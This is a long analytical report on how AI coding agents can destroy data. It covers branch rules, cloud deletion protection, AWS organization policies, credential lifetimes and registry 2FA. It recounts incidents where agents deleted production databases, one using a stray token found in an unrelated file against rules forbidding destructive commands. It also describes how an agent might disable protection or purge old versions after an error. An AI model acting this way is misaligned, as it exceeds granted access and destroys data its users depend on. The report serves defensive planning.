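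Wiz's *State of Code Security in 2025* (2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of repositories. Its published summary reports that the vast majority of GitHub Apps, which are outside programs that organizations connect to their repositories, have permission to modify code directly. The summary gives no rate for branch protection. Some agents work through such apps instead of a developer's token. Branch rules apply to these agents too, unless the team has put the app on the bypass list.

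Legit Security reports how many repositories break each of its policies. It found no protection on the default branch in 48% of repositories, and a separate count found that 48% don't enforce review by at least one person. The assessments span 18 months and cover companies with fewer than 100 developers to thousands. If the figures are right, about half of company repositories have some protection on the default branch, compared with 10% to 30% in the public samples. It is plausible that company repositories are protected more often.

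Legit Security's figures don't fit together very well, though. It reports that 36% of repositories don't enforce review by at least two people, but this can't be a share of the same repositories as the 48% that don't enforce one reviewer, because those don't enforce two either. Perhaps the 36% covers only repositories that already require one reviewer, in which case about 67% of all repositories would lack a two-reviewer rule (48% plus 36% of the remaining 52%). The figure for signed commits is as implausible as Orca Security's. If 56% of repositories allow unsigned commits, the other 44% require signatures, which would be about 85% of all the repositories with any protection. Some of these percentages probably leave out repositories where Legit Security couldn't check the policy or didn't apply it, and the 48% for unprotected branches might too.

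Another of its findings suggests that many protected branches have weak rules. On average, 33% of a company's repositories contain exposed secrets such as passwords and keys, and 30% have both exposed secrets and "branch protection issues". So about nine in ten repositories with exposed secrets have such issues, far more than the 48% with no protection at all. Teams that leave passwords in their code may be careless in general, which would explain part of the difference. The rest probably comes from repositories whose rules lack something important.

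Legit Security also reports that 46% of organizations use AI models in source code "in a risky way", and gives the example of a developer who generates code with AI in a repository that has no review step. The figure seems to include other risks, such as models from disreputable sources, so the share of organizations with AI-written code and no required review could be much smaller.

The best available estimate is that about half of company repositories have a rule on the default branch, but this could easily be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. Fewer will have a rule that blocks both force pushes and unreviewed merges, and fewer still will apply it to administrators. A company can get a much better figure for its own code, because an administrator's token lets it read every setting that outside scans have to guess.

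## Deletion protection and recoverable data in the cloud

When an agent overwrites a branch, the lost commits often survive on a colleague's laptop. A production database rarely has such a spare copy, so the damage from a wrong delete command depends mostly on the cloud provider's settings. Some settings make the provider refuse the command, while others let it go through but keep the data recoverable, at least for a while. People often call both kinds "deletion protection".

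### What one delete command does

Most of the published figures concern two AWS services: RDS, the managed database service, and S3, which stores files in containers called buckets.

| Control | One delete command with it on | One delete command with it off |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection (RDS) | AWS returns an error and the database keeps running | AWS deletes the database |
| Versioning (S3) | The file disappears from view, but S3 keeps its contents as an old version | S3 destroys the file |
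| MFA Delete (S3, with versioning) | S3 refuses to destroy an old version without a code from a second device | S3 destroys the version for anyone with permission |
| Object Lock (S3, with versioning) | S3 refuses to destroy a locked version until its retention period ends | S3 destroys the version for anyone with permission |
| Provider soft delete | The resource stops working, but the provider keeps the data for a fixed time | The provider destroys the data at once |
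| Backup outside the resource | The resource is gone, but a copy survives | The resource and its data are gone |

Only deletion protection prevents an outage. With the other controls, an application can still lose access to its data until somebody restores it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Ransomware in the Cloud* (2023) explains how attackers destroy data in S3 with the same commands an agent might send by mistake. An ordinary delete can destroy about 1,000 files in two seconds unless versioning is on, in which case it removes only the current version of each file. Versioning also preserves the old contents when someone overwrites a file, for example by copying the wrong folder into a bucket. Destroying an old version requires a separate permission, so a team can let an agent delete files without letting it destroy their old versions.

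An agent is unlikely to purge old versions by accident while tidying up files, but it might do so while deleting a whole bucket, because S3 returns an error if the bucket still contains anything, including old versions. If an agent mistook a production bucket for a leftover copy and got this error, the obvious next step would be to delete every version.

MFA Delete and Object Lock guard against this. According to AWSInsider (2021), MFA Delete requires two forms of authentication to delete a version or change the bucket's versioning state, and Object Lock lets programs write a file only once but read it many times. An agent with only the developer's stored keys can't supply the second form of authentication.

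An agent asked to cut storage costs could also cause slower data loss by adding a lifecycle rule that makes S3 delete files automatically after a certain age. It can add the rule without having permission to delete files directly. Palo Alto Networks notes that such a rule takes at least a day to start deleting files, so someone has a chance to notice.

Provider soft delete works without the customer turning anything on. Railway, a hosting company, keeps a deleted storage volume (the virtual disk that holds a customer's database) for 48 hours. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on its support forum, describes the volume as frozen during that time. An administrator can restore it through a link that Railway sends by email. AWS also waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key it manages, because deleting a key makes all the data encrypted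 with it unreadable. However, customers can immediately delete key material they imported from elsewhere.

A backup helps only if it survives the resource's deletion, and many don't. Terraform is a widely used tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a set of configuration files. When it deletes an RDS database, it also deletes the automatic backups unless the configuration tells it to keep them. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, engineers at the code host GitLab asked to change this default in one of their products so that they could still restore a database if Terraform deleted it by accident.

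### The defaults favor people over agents

Most teams probably don't change these settings, so the defaults matter a great deal. The defaults depend on how the customer creates or deletes the resource.

| Setting | How the customer does it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| RDS deletion protection | Web console | On, at least for production databases |
| RDS deletion protection | Programming interface (API) | Off |
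| RDS deletion protection | Terraform | Off |
| Deleting RDS automatic backups along with the database | Terraform | Yes |
| S3 versioning, MFA Delete and Object Lock | Any | Off |
| Railway's 48-hour recovery window for volumes | Dashboard | On |
| Railway's 48-hour recovery window for volumes | API, until late April 2026 | Not available |
| Railway's 48-hour recovery window for volumes | API, since then | On |

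The Terraform defaults appear in a copy of its documentation that OpenFabr hosts. The sources disagree slightly about the RDS console. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* agrees with AWS that deletion protection is on for databases created there. Tenable, a security company, says this is true only if the user chose the "production" option during setup. Tenable refers to AWS's 2018 announcement, so the console may have changed since. If Tenable is right, a database that began as a test and later became essential may never have had protection.

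An agent usually creates databases outside the console, so it has to add the line that sets deletion protection itself. Datadog's check for templates in CloudFormation, AWS's own counterpart to Terraform, fails any database whose template doesn't mention the setting.

Some evidence suggests that defaults affect what people do. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2023) examined 812 open-source projects that use Terraform. Projects on AWS and Azure did well at keeping passwords and keys out of their configuration files. The paper attributes this partly to the providers' default configurations.

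### Measured rates for stored files

The most direct figures for S3 come from Dig Security, a data security company: 31% of buckets had versioning and 1% had Object Lock, according to a Palo Alto Networks article dated November 29, 2023. The data covers tens of thousands of buckets in hundreds of customers' AWS accounts, according to Global Security Mag's *Dig Security released ransomware research* (2023).

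Those accounts include development as well as production. Many of the buckets must have held logs, temporary files or test data, for which versioning is a waste of money. The versioning rate for data a company would miss is therefore probably higher than 31%. Dig Security had identified which buckets held sensitive data, so it could have measured this, but for those buckets it published only the share that kept access logs (67%).

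Neither publication gives a rate for MFA Delete. It works only on buckets with versioning, so at most 31% of the buckets in this sample can have had it. The rate is probably much closer to the 1% for Object Lock, since both are extra steps for teams that have already turned on versioning. This is a guess, but an agent with full S3 permissions could probably destroy the contents of well over 90% of the buckets permanently if it also deleted the old versions.

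In more recent data from Orca Security, 71% of organizations had versioning disabled and 51% had backup disabled for critical storage. These figures come from its chapter on infrastructure as code, which means managing cloud resources through configuration files, as Terraform does. The 71% is a share of organizations, so it isn't directly comparable to the 69% of buckets that lacked versioning in 2023. If each bucket independently had a 69% chance of lacking versioning, an organization with just five buckets would have a 99.7% chance of at least one without it (1 − 0.31^5), and nearly every organization should have had the finding. Either versioning has become more common, or a few organizations own most of the unversioned buckets, or Orca Security counts something narrower than having at least one unversioned bucket.

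Orca Security's denominator is also unclear. It reports that 75% of organizations manage infrastructure through code, but that 84% deploy unencrypted storage through such code. Both can't be shares of the same organizations. If the storage findings cover only organizations that use infrastructure as code, the 71% is about 53% of the whole sample. If they come from scans of live cloud accounts, they may include buckets that people created by hand. In both cases, the figures show that these gaps are common, but not how much of an organization's data is at risk.

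Tenable's *The Urgent Threat of Ransomware to S3 Buckets Due to Misconfigurations*, based on research from 2021, searched customers' cloud environments for easy-to-compromise identities that could destroy or lock up at least 90% of the buckets in an AWS account. It counted an identity only if the buckets lacked effective protection. Every environment in the sample had at least one such identity. The study selected the worst account in each environment, so it doesn't show how often versioning or MFA Delete is switched on.

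Its findings about old credentials may be more relevant to agents. In almost 80% of environments, some users had valid access keys with this power that had gone unused for at least 180 days. An agent that searches a developer's disk for a working credential could find one of these keys.

Academic research on Terraform hasn't measured deletion controls separately. Verdet and colleagues ran Checkov, a tool that inspects configuration files without deploying anything, and found that AWS projects passed 76.5% of its checks, against 64% for Google Cloud and 58.6% for Azure. They sorted the checks into eight categories, including encryption, access policy and logging, but none for deletion or backups. A good pass rate is therefore weak evidence of what a delete command would do.

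### An estimate for database deletion protection

No security vendor, cloud provider or academic group seems to have published the share of databases that have deletion protection on. Several vendors could, because they already sell products that check for it. Amazon Web Services has its own check, *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled*. In Aurora, one of the database types that RDS offers, instances work together in clusters and deletion protection is set for the whole cluster. According to its documentation, the check lists some of these instances as "not applicable", so treating them as unprotected would undercount the protected databases.

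The defaults allow a rough estimate for production databases on RDS:

share protected = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Here c is the share of databases that people created in the console, p is the share of those that still have protection, and q is the share of the rest for which someone turned it on.

| | c | p | q | Share protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Middle | 30% | 80% | 25% | about 40% |
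| High | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |

All the inputs are guesses. The values for c assume that most production databases are now created from code. Orca Security's 75% is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because an organization can use Terraform for some resources and the console for others. The values for q are based on other settings that are off by default. About 31% of S3 buckets had versioning, and between 10% and 30% of public repositories had some branch protection. A production database matters more than an average bucket or repository, which is a reason to lean toward the high end. But Datadog rates a missing deletion-protection setting as low severity and Trend Micro, a security company, rates it as medium, so a team with a long list of alerts may not reach it for months.

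A delete command would therefore fail on an estimated 20% to 65% of production RDS databases. For a database that an agent created, q alone is the better estimate, unless the agent turned on protection. These figures cover only the first delete command. As with branch rules, anyone whose credential can change the setting can turn protection off and try again, unless an organization-wide policy forbids the change.

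### PocketOS: no recovery window in the API

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the most detailed account of its data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

On April 24, 2026, Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used an API token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Railway carried out the agent's single `volumeDelete` request without asking for confirmation, which deleted the production database. Crane says the whole episode took nine seconds.

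When he asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own past behavior is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the rest of the incident. The project's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone had requested them, but the agent ran one anyway.

Railway's backups of the volume disappeared with it, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect their cars.

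Reports differ on the date and on what PocketOS lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, is listed under April 27 and describes significant data loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) also reported a three-month gap in the data. Crane's own text places the incident on a Friday, one day after a Railway announcement of April 23, so it happened on April 24. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

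Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" of customers' data at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, whether or not customers have set up any backups themselves. The request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway could still reach the data. Abdelwahab doesn't describe the recovery itself, but the data probably came from the disaster backups.

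The most useful guardrail, Railway's 48-hour recovery window for deleted volumes, was unavailable to PocketOS. The window applied to volumes deleted in Railway's dashboard, but deleting a volume through the API destroyed it at once, and customers had no setting to change that. Railway already knew about the difference. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer who had deleted the wrong volume with the same API request asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the API bypassed the safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. Railway extended the window to the API only after the PocketOS incident became public.

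With that window in place, PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane could probably have restored the volume the same afternoon, because he noticed the deletion and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A less attentive company might have missed the window, since one that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon.

Accounts differ on whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but that its token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the agent, but one for managing the production site's domains might not have, because Abdelwahab describes limits on where a project token works and mentions none on what it can do there.

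### DataTalks.Club: deletion protection was off

DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Grigorev, lost the course database and then got it back, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Alexey Grigorev wanted to move a different website to AWS. He had Claude Code add it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he went ahead with the combined setup.

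Terraform keeps a state file, which records the cloud resources it manages. It deletes only what the file lists. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. The accident on the night of February 26, 2026 then went as follows:

1. With no state file, Terraform had no record of the existing system and planned to build all of it again. The agent was already carrying out the plan when Grigorev stopped it. As he later explained in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts.
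2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates it had just created. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new laptop.
3. The agent unpacked the old file into the folder it was working in. The state file now listed the production system, and Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Some duplicates were awkward to remove one at a time, so the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, and he let it run.

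The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, which distribute traffic among the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but RDS had deleted the automatic backups with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS found a backup that he couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

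The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, dated March 7, describes the data as lost, but Fortune (2026) confirms Grigorev's account that AWS support helped him restore it.

RDS had offered deletion protection since 2018, but it was off for this database. Grigorev turned it on the next day. He had managed the database through Terraform, so most likely he had never changed the default.

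Deletion protection would probably have saved the database, but the website would still have gone down. `terraform destroy` would have removed the servers and load balancers, then stopped with an error at the database. Grigorev rebuilt the other parts fairly quickly while he waited for AWS, so the outage might have lasted a few hours instead of a day. Keeping the automatic backups, the setting GitLab's engineers wanted, would also have let him restore the database without AWS's help.

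The agent might have got past the error. It had turned to `terraform destroy` because another way of deleting things wasn't working, and with permission prompts off it could have disabled the protection and tried again. But Grigorev was half watching, and an error with his production database's name in it would have been a much clearer warning than anything he saw that night. He accepts that a command can remove the protection, but values the friction it adds.

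Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also exports a copy of the database to S3 every night, outside Terraform's control, so another `terraform destroy` couldn't delete the backup too. A second nightly job creates a new database from the automatic backup and runs a query to check that it works.

### Backups that only the provider can reach

Both companies got their data back from copies that they couldn't reach themselves. It would be risky to conclude that cloud providers can usually undo a deletion, because both cases became well known and both founders pressed their providers for help within hours. A Railway employee told the customer who made the same mistake on April 13 that the data was gone, although the disaster backups that Railway later described should have covered that volume too. The forum thread closed automatically after inactivity, with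 no sign of a recovery.

A provider's hidden copies also don't help when the deletion happens inside the database. Some time after the PocketOS incident, a company that teaches science to children lost its bookings, customer details and financial records to `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. The customer asked Railway to use the disaster backups that Railway had written about (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer was told that Railway couldn't help without backups the customer had set up, because the volume was intact and the database had correctly carried out the command. It's unclear from the thread who or what ran the command, but an agent with the database password could run it as easily as a person could.

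Deletion protection on RDS wouldn't block that command either. But the database would still exist, so its automatic backups would survive and the customer could restore an earlier copy. Railway's customers have to set up backups themselves. Railway's *Backups* describes manual backups and daily, weekly or monthly schedules. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously copies a database's change log to a separate storage bucket and can restore the database to any moment in the archive. That would undo a dropped schema with almost no data loss if the customer had turned it on beforehand.

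## Organization-wide cloud policies and short-lived credentials

An agent that has inherited an administrator's credential can use it to switch off deletion protection. To restrain the agent, a company needs a rule that the account's own administrators can't change.

Companies usually spread their AWS resources over several accounts, such as one for production and one for testing, and group them with AWS Organizations. One account, the management account, runs the group, and the rest are member accounts. From the management account, a company can limit what member accounts may do by attaching a service control policy (SCP) to one account, a folder of accounts or the whole organization.

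### How a service control policy blocks a deletion

An SCP can restrict permissions but never grants them. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a request must be permitted by the account's own policies and allowed by the SCPs at every level above the account. A denial at any level overrides any permission, including an administrator's full access to the account. It also applies to the root user, the account's original login.

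The core of an SCP that would have saved the `orders` database might look like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "rds:DeleteDBCluster",
    "s3:DeleteBucket",
    "s3:DeleteObjectVersion",
    "s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/DataAdmin"
    }
  }
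}
```

The `*` after `Resource` covers every database and bucket in the accounts the policy applies to, including any created later. Deletion protection has to be turned on for each database separately, and an agent that creates a database might not turn it on.

The list of denied actions has to be thorough. If it left out the last one, an agent could still make S3 delete files by adding a lifecycle rule. No SCP can stop `DROP SCHEMA`, because that command goes straight to the database without passing through AWS's permission checks.

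The condition at the end exempts a role called `DataAdmin`, since companies sometimes need to delete a database. Without an exemption, the policy would block the developer as well as the agent, because AWS can't distinguish the developer's shell commands from the agent's.

If a policy exempts a role by name, such as `DataAdmin`, an account administrator could create a role with that name and use it to bypass the policy. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* shows one way to prevent this, with policies that reserve a path for special roles and forbid anyone except one AWS-controlled role from creating or editing anything there.

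SCPs have no effect in the management account. An agent with administrator credentials there can delete whatever the account holds. It can also turn off SCPs for the entire organization, which detaches all of them. AWS warns that turning the feature back on doesn't reattach them. A company with only one AWS account gets no protection from SCPs, because an organization's sole account is its management account.

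### What a data perimeter checks

A data perimeter is a set of rules that reject requests from outside a company's trusted accounts or networks. AWS's *Perimeter overview* gives three conditions for access:

- The identity belongs to the organization, or is AWS acting for it.
- The resource belongs to the organization, or AWS operates it on the organization's behalf.
- The request comes from an expected network.

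Companies can write these conditions into the policy of a single storage bucket or into organization-wide policies. An SCP limits what the organization's own identities can do, while a resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone can do to the organization's resources. For example, if a team lets an outside contractor's account read a bucket, the company's RCPs apply to the contractor but its SCPs don't.

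When an agent on a developer's laptop in the office tries to delete `orders`, it meets all three conditions. It uses the developer's role, the database belongs to the company, and the request comes from the company's network. AWS notes that expected networks usually include the company's own range of internet addresses. A network rule might block the same agent on a café's Wi-Fi, but it would also block the developer, who would presumably connect to the company's VPN and keep working.

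Perimeters help when an attacker tricks an agent into revealing a key, because the attacker can't use the key from elsewhere. AWS lists preventing the use of company credentials outside the corporate environment as one purpose of a perimeter, but it describes perimeters as coarse-grained controls that don't replace detailed permissions. They mainly defend against theft, not against a mistaken delete command from a trusted machine.

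### What Datadog counted

The best figures on organization-wide policies come from Datadog, which analyzed thousands of its customers' organizations in September 2026 and found that 96% use AWS Organizations and 55% have some kind of data perimeter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) dates Datadog's report to November 10.

| Where the perimeter rule is | 2025 | 2026 |
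|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 40% | 55% |
| S3 bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| VPC endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The denominator for this table is all organizations with at least one S3 bucket, VPC endpoint, SCP or RCP, which must be nearly every AWS customer. A VPC endpoint is a private connection between a company's network inside AWS and an AWS service. *A deep dive into AWS data perimeter misconfigurations*, an article by Mooney on Datadog's own site, describes the 2025 organization-level figure as under 1% of the organizations that have perimeters. But by Datadog's published method, it was 0.7% of all eligible organizations, or nearly 2% of those with perimeters.

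The 55% figure is very weak evidence of protection against an agent that runs a delete command. Most of it comes from bucket policies, and each of those covers only one bucket and no databases. A VPC endpoint policy applies only to requests that use the private connection, so it doesn't cover requests from a laptop that reaches AWS over the public internet.

The 96% is a loose upper limit on the share of organizations that use SCPs. SCPs aren't available to organizations that use the service only to combine their bills. AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that when a company enables SCPs, AWS attaches a policy that allows everything. A company can therefore have an SCP on every account without restricting anything. AWS's *RCP evaluation* describes a similar default for RCPs.

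Datadog also found that 14% of organizations run EC2 instances, Amazon's rented virtual machines, in their management account, up from 9% in 2025. Their SCPs don't protect those machines. The share with something important in the management account could be higher, because Datadog counted only EC2 and a company might keep databases or storage there without any virtual machines. It could also be lower, because some of the machines may run only harmless administrative jobs.

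### How many organizations forbid deletion

The 2.3% figure doesn't measure this. Datadog counted an SCP only if it contained one of a dozen or so conditions about accounts, organizations or networks. The example policy above has none of them, because its `aws:PrincipalArn` condition isn't on the list, so Datadog wouldn't count a company that used that policy to protect all its databases. The count would also include a company whose SCP blocks requests from unknown networks, even if every employee could delete everything while on the office network.

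AWS's managed policies show that an organization-wide perimeter doesn't necessarily protect against deletion. In a new version of AWS, so far open to a limited number of customers, AWS writes the organization's policies itself. Every project gets a fixed RCP that keeps outsiders away from S3 and 24 other services, so all of these customers would count as having an organization-wide perimeter. The SCPs forbid closing the account or leaving the organization, but none is aimed at stopping the deletion of databases or buckets. If AWS extends these defaults to everyone, the 0.4% figure could rise enormously without making databases any harder for an agent to delete.

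The optional spending limit makes recovery slightly harder. As a project nears its limit, AWS applies SCPs that stop users from creating databases or restoring them from snapshots, but still let them delete databases. This is sensible for controlling costs, but if an agent deleted the production database at that point, the owner would have to get the restriction lifted before restoring a copy.

No one seems to have published the share of organizations with SCPs that forbid deletion. Datadog probably could, because it already checks its customers' SCPs for other statements. NDX:Try AWS's *Service Control Policies* (2026) describes how one organization that manages a pool of AWS accounts uses SCPs. It enforces 19, including the default that allows everything. It blocks all writes to accounts that are waiting for a user or in quarantine, while accounts in active use get restrictions meant to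 avoid costs. Its strongest policies therefore cover the accounts where an agent is least likely to be working.

Companies have some reason to avoid deletion bans. Terraform regularly deletes resources to replace them, so a ban that covers its role would break ordinary deployments. Policy size limits are less of a reason than they were, because AWS (2026) raised the number of SCPs allowed at each level from 5 to 10 and the maximum length of each from 5,120 to 10,240 characters.

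A plausible guess is that 2% to 15% of organizations use an SCP to forbid deleting production databases. The low end assumes that these bans are about as rare as perimeters in SCPs, and the high end allows for the fact that the bans are much simpler to write. Neither figure is a firm limit, and a single good measurement could prove the whole range wrong.

### Which credentials an agent can inherit

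Where no policy forbids deletion, whether an agent can delete something depends largely on which credentials it can reach. Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,800 cloud security executives and practitioners in 10 countries, according to DQ Channels' *Palo Alto Networks report highlights sensitive data exposure as top AI risk*. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports that the survey found 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. This is the closest figure to a rate of inherited credentials, but it is rough because the executives surveyed may be reporting what they believe their engineers do.

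Credentials are slowly becoming shorter-lived. Datadog found that 63% of organizations use only a central login system (federated login) for the AWS console, up from 55% in 2024. AWS issues temporary credentials after such a login. In the other 37%, at least some people log in as IAM users, which are AWS identities with their own passwords and, often, permanent access keys.

The 63% figure is based on console logins, but agents mostly use the command line. A company whose staff all log in centrally may still have IAM users for its programs, with their permanent keys in a file on somebody's laptop. The share of organizations where an agent could find no permanent AWS key is therefore probably lower than 63%.

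Among IAM users with at least one active permanent key, 30% have a key that is more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share is 29%. The 30% figure is not a share of all developers, because it leaves out everyone without an active key and many IAM users exist only for software.

Build pipelines also need cloud credentials. With a long-lived key, somebody creates the key and pastes it into the pipeline's settings. With keyless login, the pipeline presents a signed token that identifies it, and the cloud provider returns credentials that soon expire. Datadog compared the two methods among organizations that deploy through GitHub Actions:

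| Cloud | Keyless only | Both | Long-lived keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

In 2024, the AWS figure for using only keyless authentication was 37%. Datadog identified these pipelines by GitHub's IP addresses, so it would have missed those that run on a company's own machines.

Keyless login removes one reason to keep a powerful key on a laptop, but it doesn't stop an agent from using the pipeline. If the agent can push a change to the pipeline's instructions, GitHub may run the agent's command with the pipeline's permissions, and the cloud provider will accept it because it comes from the right repository. Help Net Security reports that nearly three-quarters of organizations let agents modify code, pipeline configuration or production environments. A rule requiring review would help more here than a shorter-lived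 credential, as would a similar rule for package uploads.

### Why expiry limits theft more than mistakes

If malware copies a developer's permanent AWS key, the thief can use it until somebody revokes it. Organizations in Palo Alto Networks' survey take an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised credentials. AWS has sample code for agents that requests credentials lasting one hour, so a stolen copy of those would stop working within an hour.

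An agent that has misunderstood its task can destroy data in much less than an hour. At the speed Palo Alto Networks gives for S3, an agent could delete 1.8 million files in an hour, and PocketOS lost its database in seconds. Credential expiry may not interrupt a longer task, because the AWS client can renew temporary credentials automatically for as long as the developer's login session lasts.

Short lifetimes do help with credentials that an agent finds by chance. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired after an hour, Railway would most likely have rejected the request. The long-unused keys that Tenable found would most likely have been unusable too if they had expired that quickly.

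While an agent is working, what a credential permits matters more than how long it lasts. The one-hour credentials in AWS's sample code would protect a database because they also carry a read-only policy. But the sample is for agents whose code the company controls. With a ready-made assistant such as Claude Code, the developer chooses a profile in advance. AWS recommends creating a narrower role for agents but concedes that developers have to select it. An agent with shell access can also name a different profile in its commands, so the narrower role offers little protection if an administrator's profile is on the same machine.

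ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS announced IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference, which will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and its own credentials. A company could then presumably write an SCP that stops agents, but not developers, from deleting resources. It would still have to prevent agents from accessing developers' credentials.

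## Two-factor authentication on package registries

Two-factor authentication (2FA) makes an inherited credential less dangerous because the service also requires something that isn't stored on the developer's machine. Package registries mostly accept two kinds of second factor. One is a short-lived code from a phone app, known as a time-based one-time password (TOTP). The other is a hardware key or passkey, which is much harder to phish because it responds only to the genuine site.

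Whether 2FA stops an agent from releasing a package depends on whether the registry offers it, requires it, and asks for it at the moment of publishing. PyPI has required 2FA of every user since January 2024, but it doesn't ask for it when a package is uploaded with a stored token. This lets build servers publish with nobody there to tap a key, but it also lets an agent publish with a token it finds on a laptop.

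### Which registries require 2FA

These were the policies of six large registries in August 2026. The package counts come from ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages.

| Registry | Packages | Offers 2FA | Requires 2FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.75 million | Yes | From maintainers of high-impact packages, in stages since 2022 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0.93 million | Yes | From all users since January 2024 |
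| NuGet (.NET) | 0.84 million | Through Microsoft accounts | From all users since 2022 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 0.62 million | Only through a linked GitHub or Google account | No |
| crates.io (Rust) | 0.33 million | Through GitHub accounts | No |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 0.21 million | Yes | From owners of packages with over 180 million downloads |

npm started with the maintainers of the 100 packages that the most other packages depend on. According to GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022), maintainers without 2FA had to set it up before they could take certain actions, such as changing their email address or adding another maintainer. Those examples concern control of the account, not uploads. npm extended the rule to the top 500 packages that May and later to all "high-impact" packages, which GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* defines as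 those with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents.

crates.io has no login of its own, so its users have whatever protection is on their GitHub accounts. It could refuse accounts without 2FA, because GitHub makes that information available to other programs, but so far it hasn't done so. Maven Central instead requires a cryptographic signature on every file. That proves the publisher had a signing key, and an agent might find the key on the same laptop as the upload token.

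PyPI and NuGet are the only registries with a universal requirement among 25 for which ecosyste.ms gives counts. They hold about 1.77 million of the 13.1 million packages, or 13.5%. This percentage depends heavily on what counts as a universal requirement and which registries are eligible:

- npm has 44% of all the packages. By August 2026, publishing there took either 2FA or a token that had been exempted from it. Counting that as a universal requirement would raise the total to 57%.
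- Go's package service has 2.3 million packages but no publisher accounts, because it copies code from wherever the authors host it. Leaving out Go and three smaller registries without conventional accounts raises the 13.5% to 16.6%.
- npm and RubyGems aim their requirements at the most popular packages, so the share of downloads that come from maintainers with mandatory 2FA must be much higher than the share of packages.

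PyPI counts toward all of these percentages but still accepts stored tokens, so none of them measures the chance that a registry will block an agent's release.

### How many people have enrolled

npm introduced 2FA in October 2017, and at first few people used it. Baldwin, in *npm Security 2019 in Review*, put the share of maintainers "covered by 2FA" at 9.27%. Adam Baldwin was then npm's vice president of security, and he gave the share who should be covered as 100%. His figure is far too old to describe npm today, but it gives some idea of what happens when a registry offers 2FA without requiring it.

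Requiring 2FA seems to work much better. GitHub (2022) announced that it would require 2FA from everyone who contributes code on its site. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. That rate covers only the contributors GitHub selected, based partly on how much damage someone could do with their accounts, not all GitHub users.

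The same post reports a 54% increase in 2FA adoption among all active contributors, but that doesn't show the overall rate either. If the share with 2FA grew by 54% from its earlier level, it could have gone from 20% to 31% or from 60% to 92%.

More recent evidence for npm comes from Peruma, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*. They emailed 1,000 npm developers in 2025 and got 75 usable responses. Of these, 60 developers, or 80%, said they used 2FA on their npm accounts. (The paper prints 27.03% beside this answer, which is its share of all the boxes that respondents ticked.)

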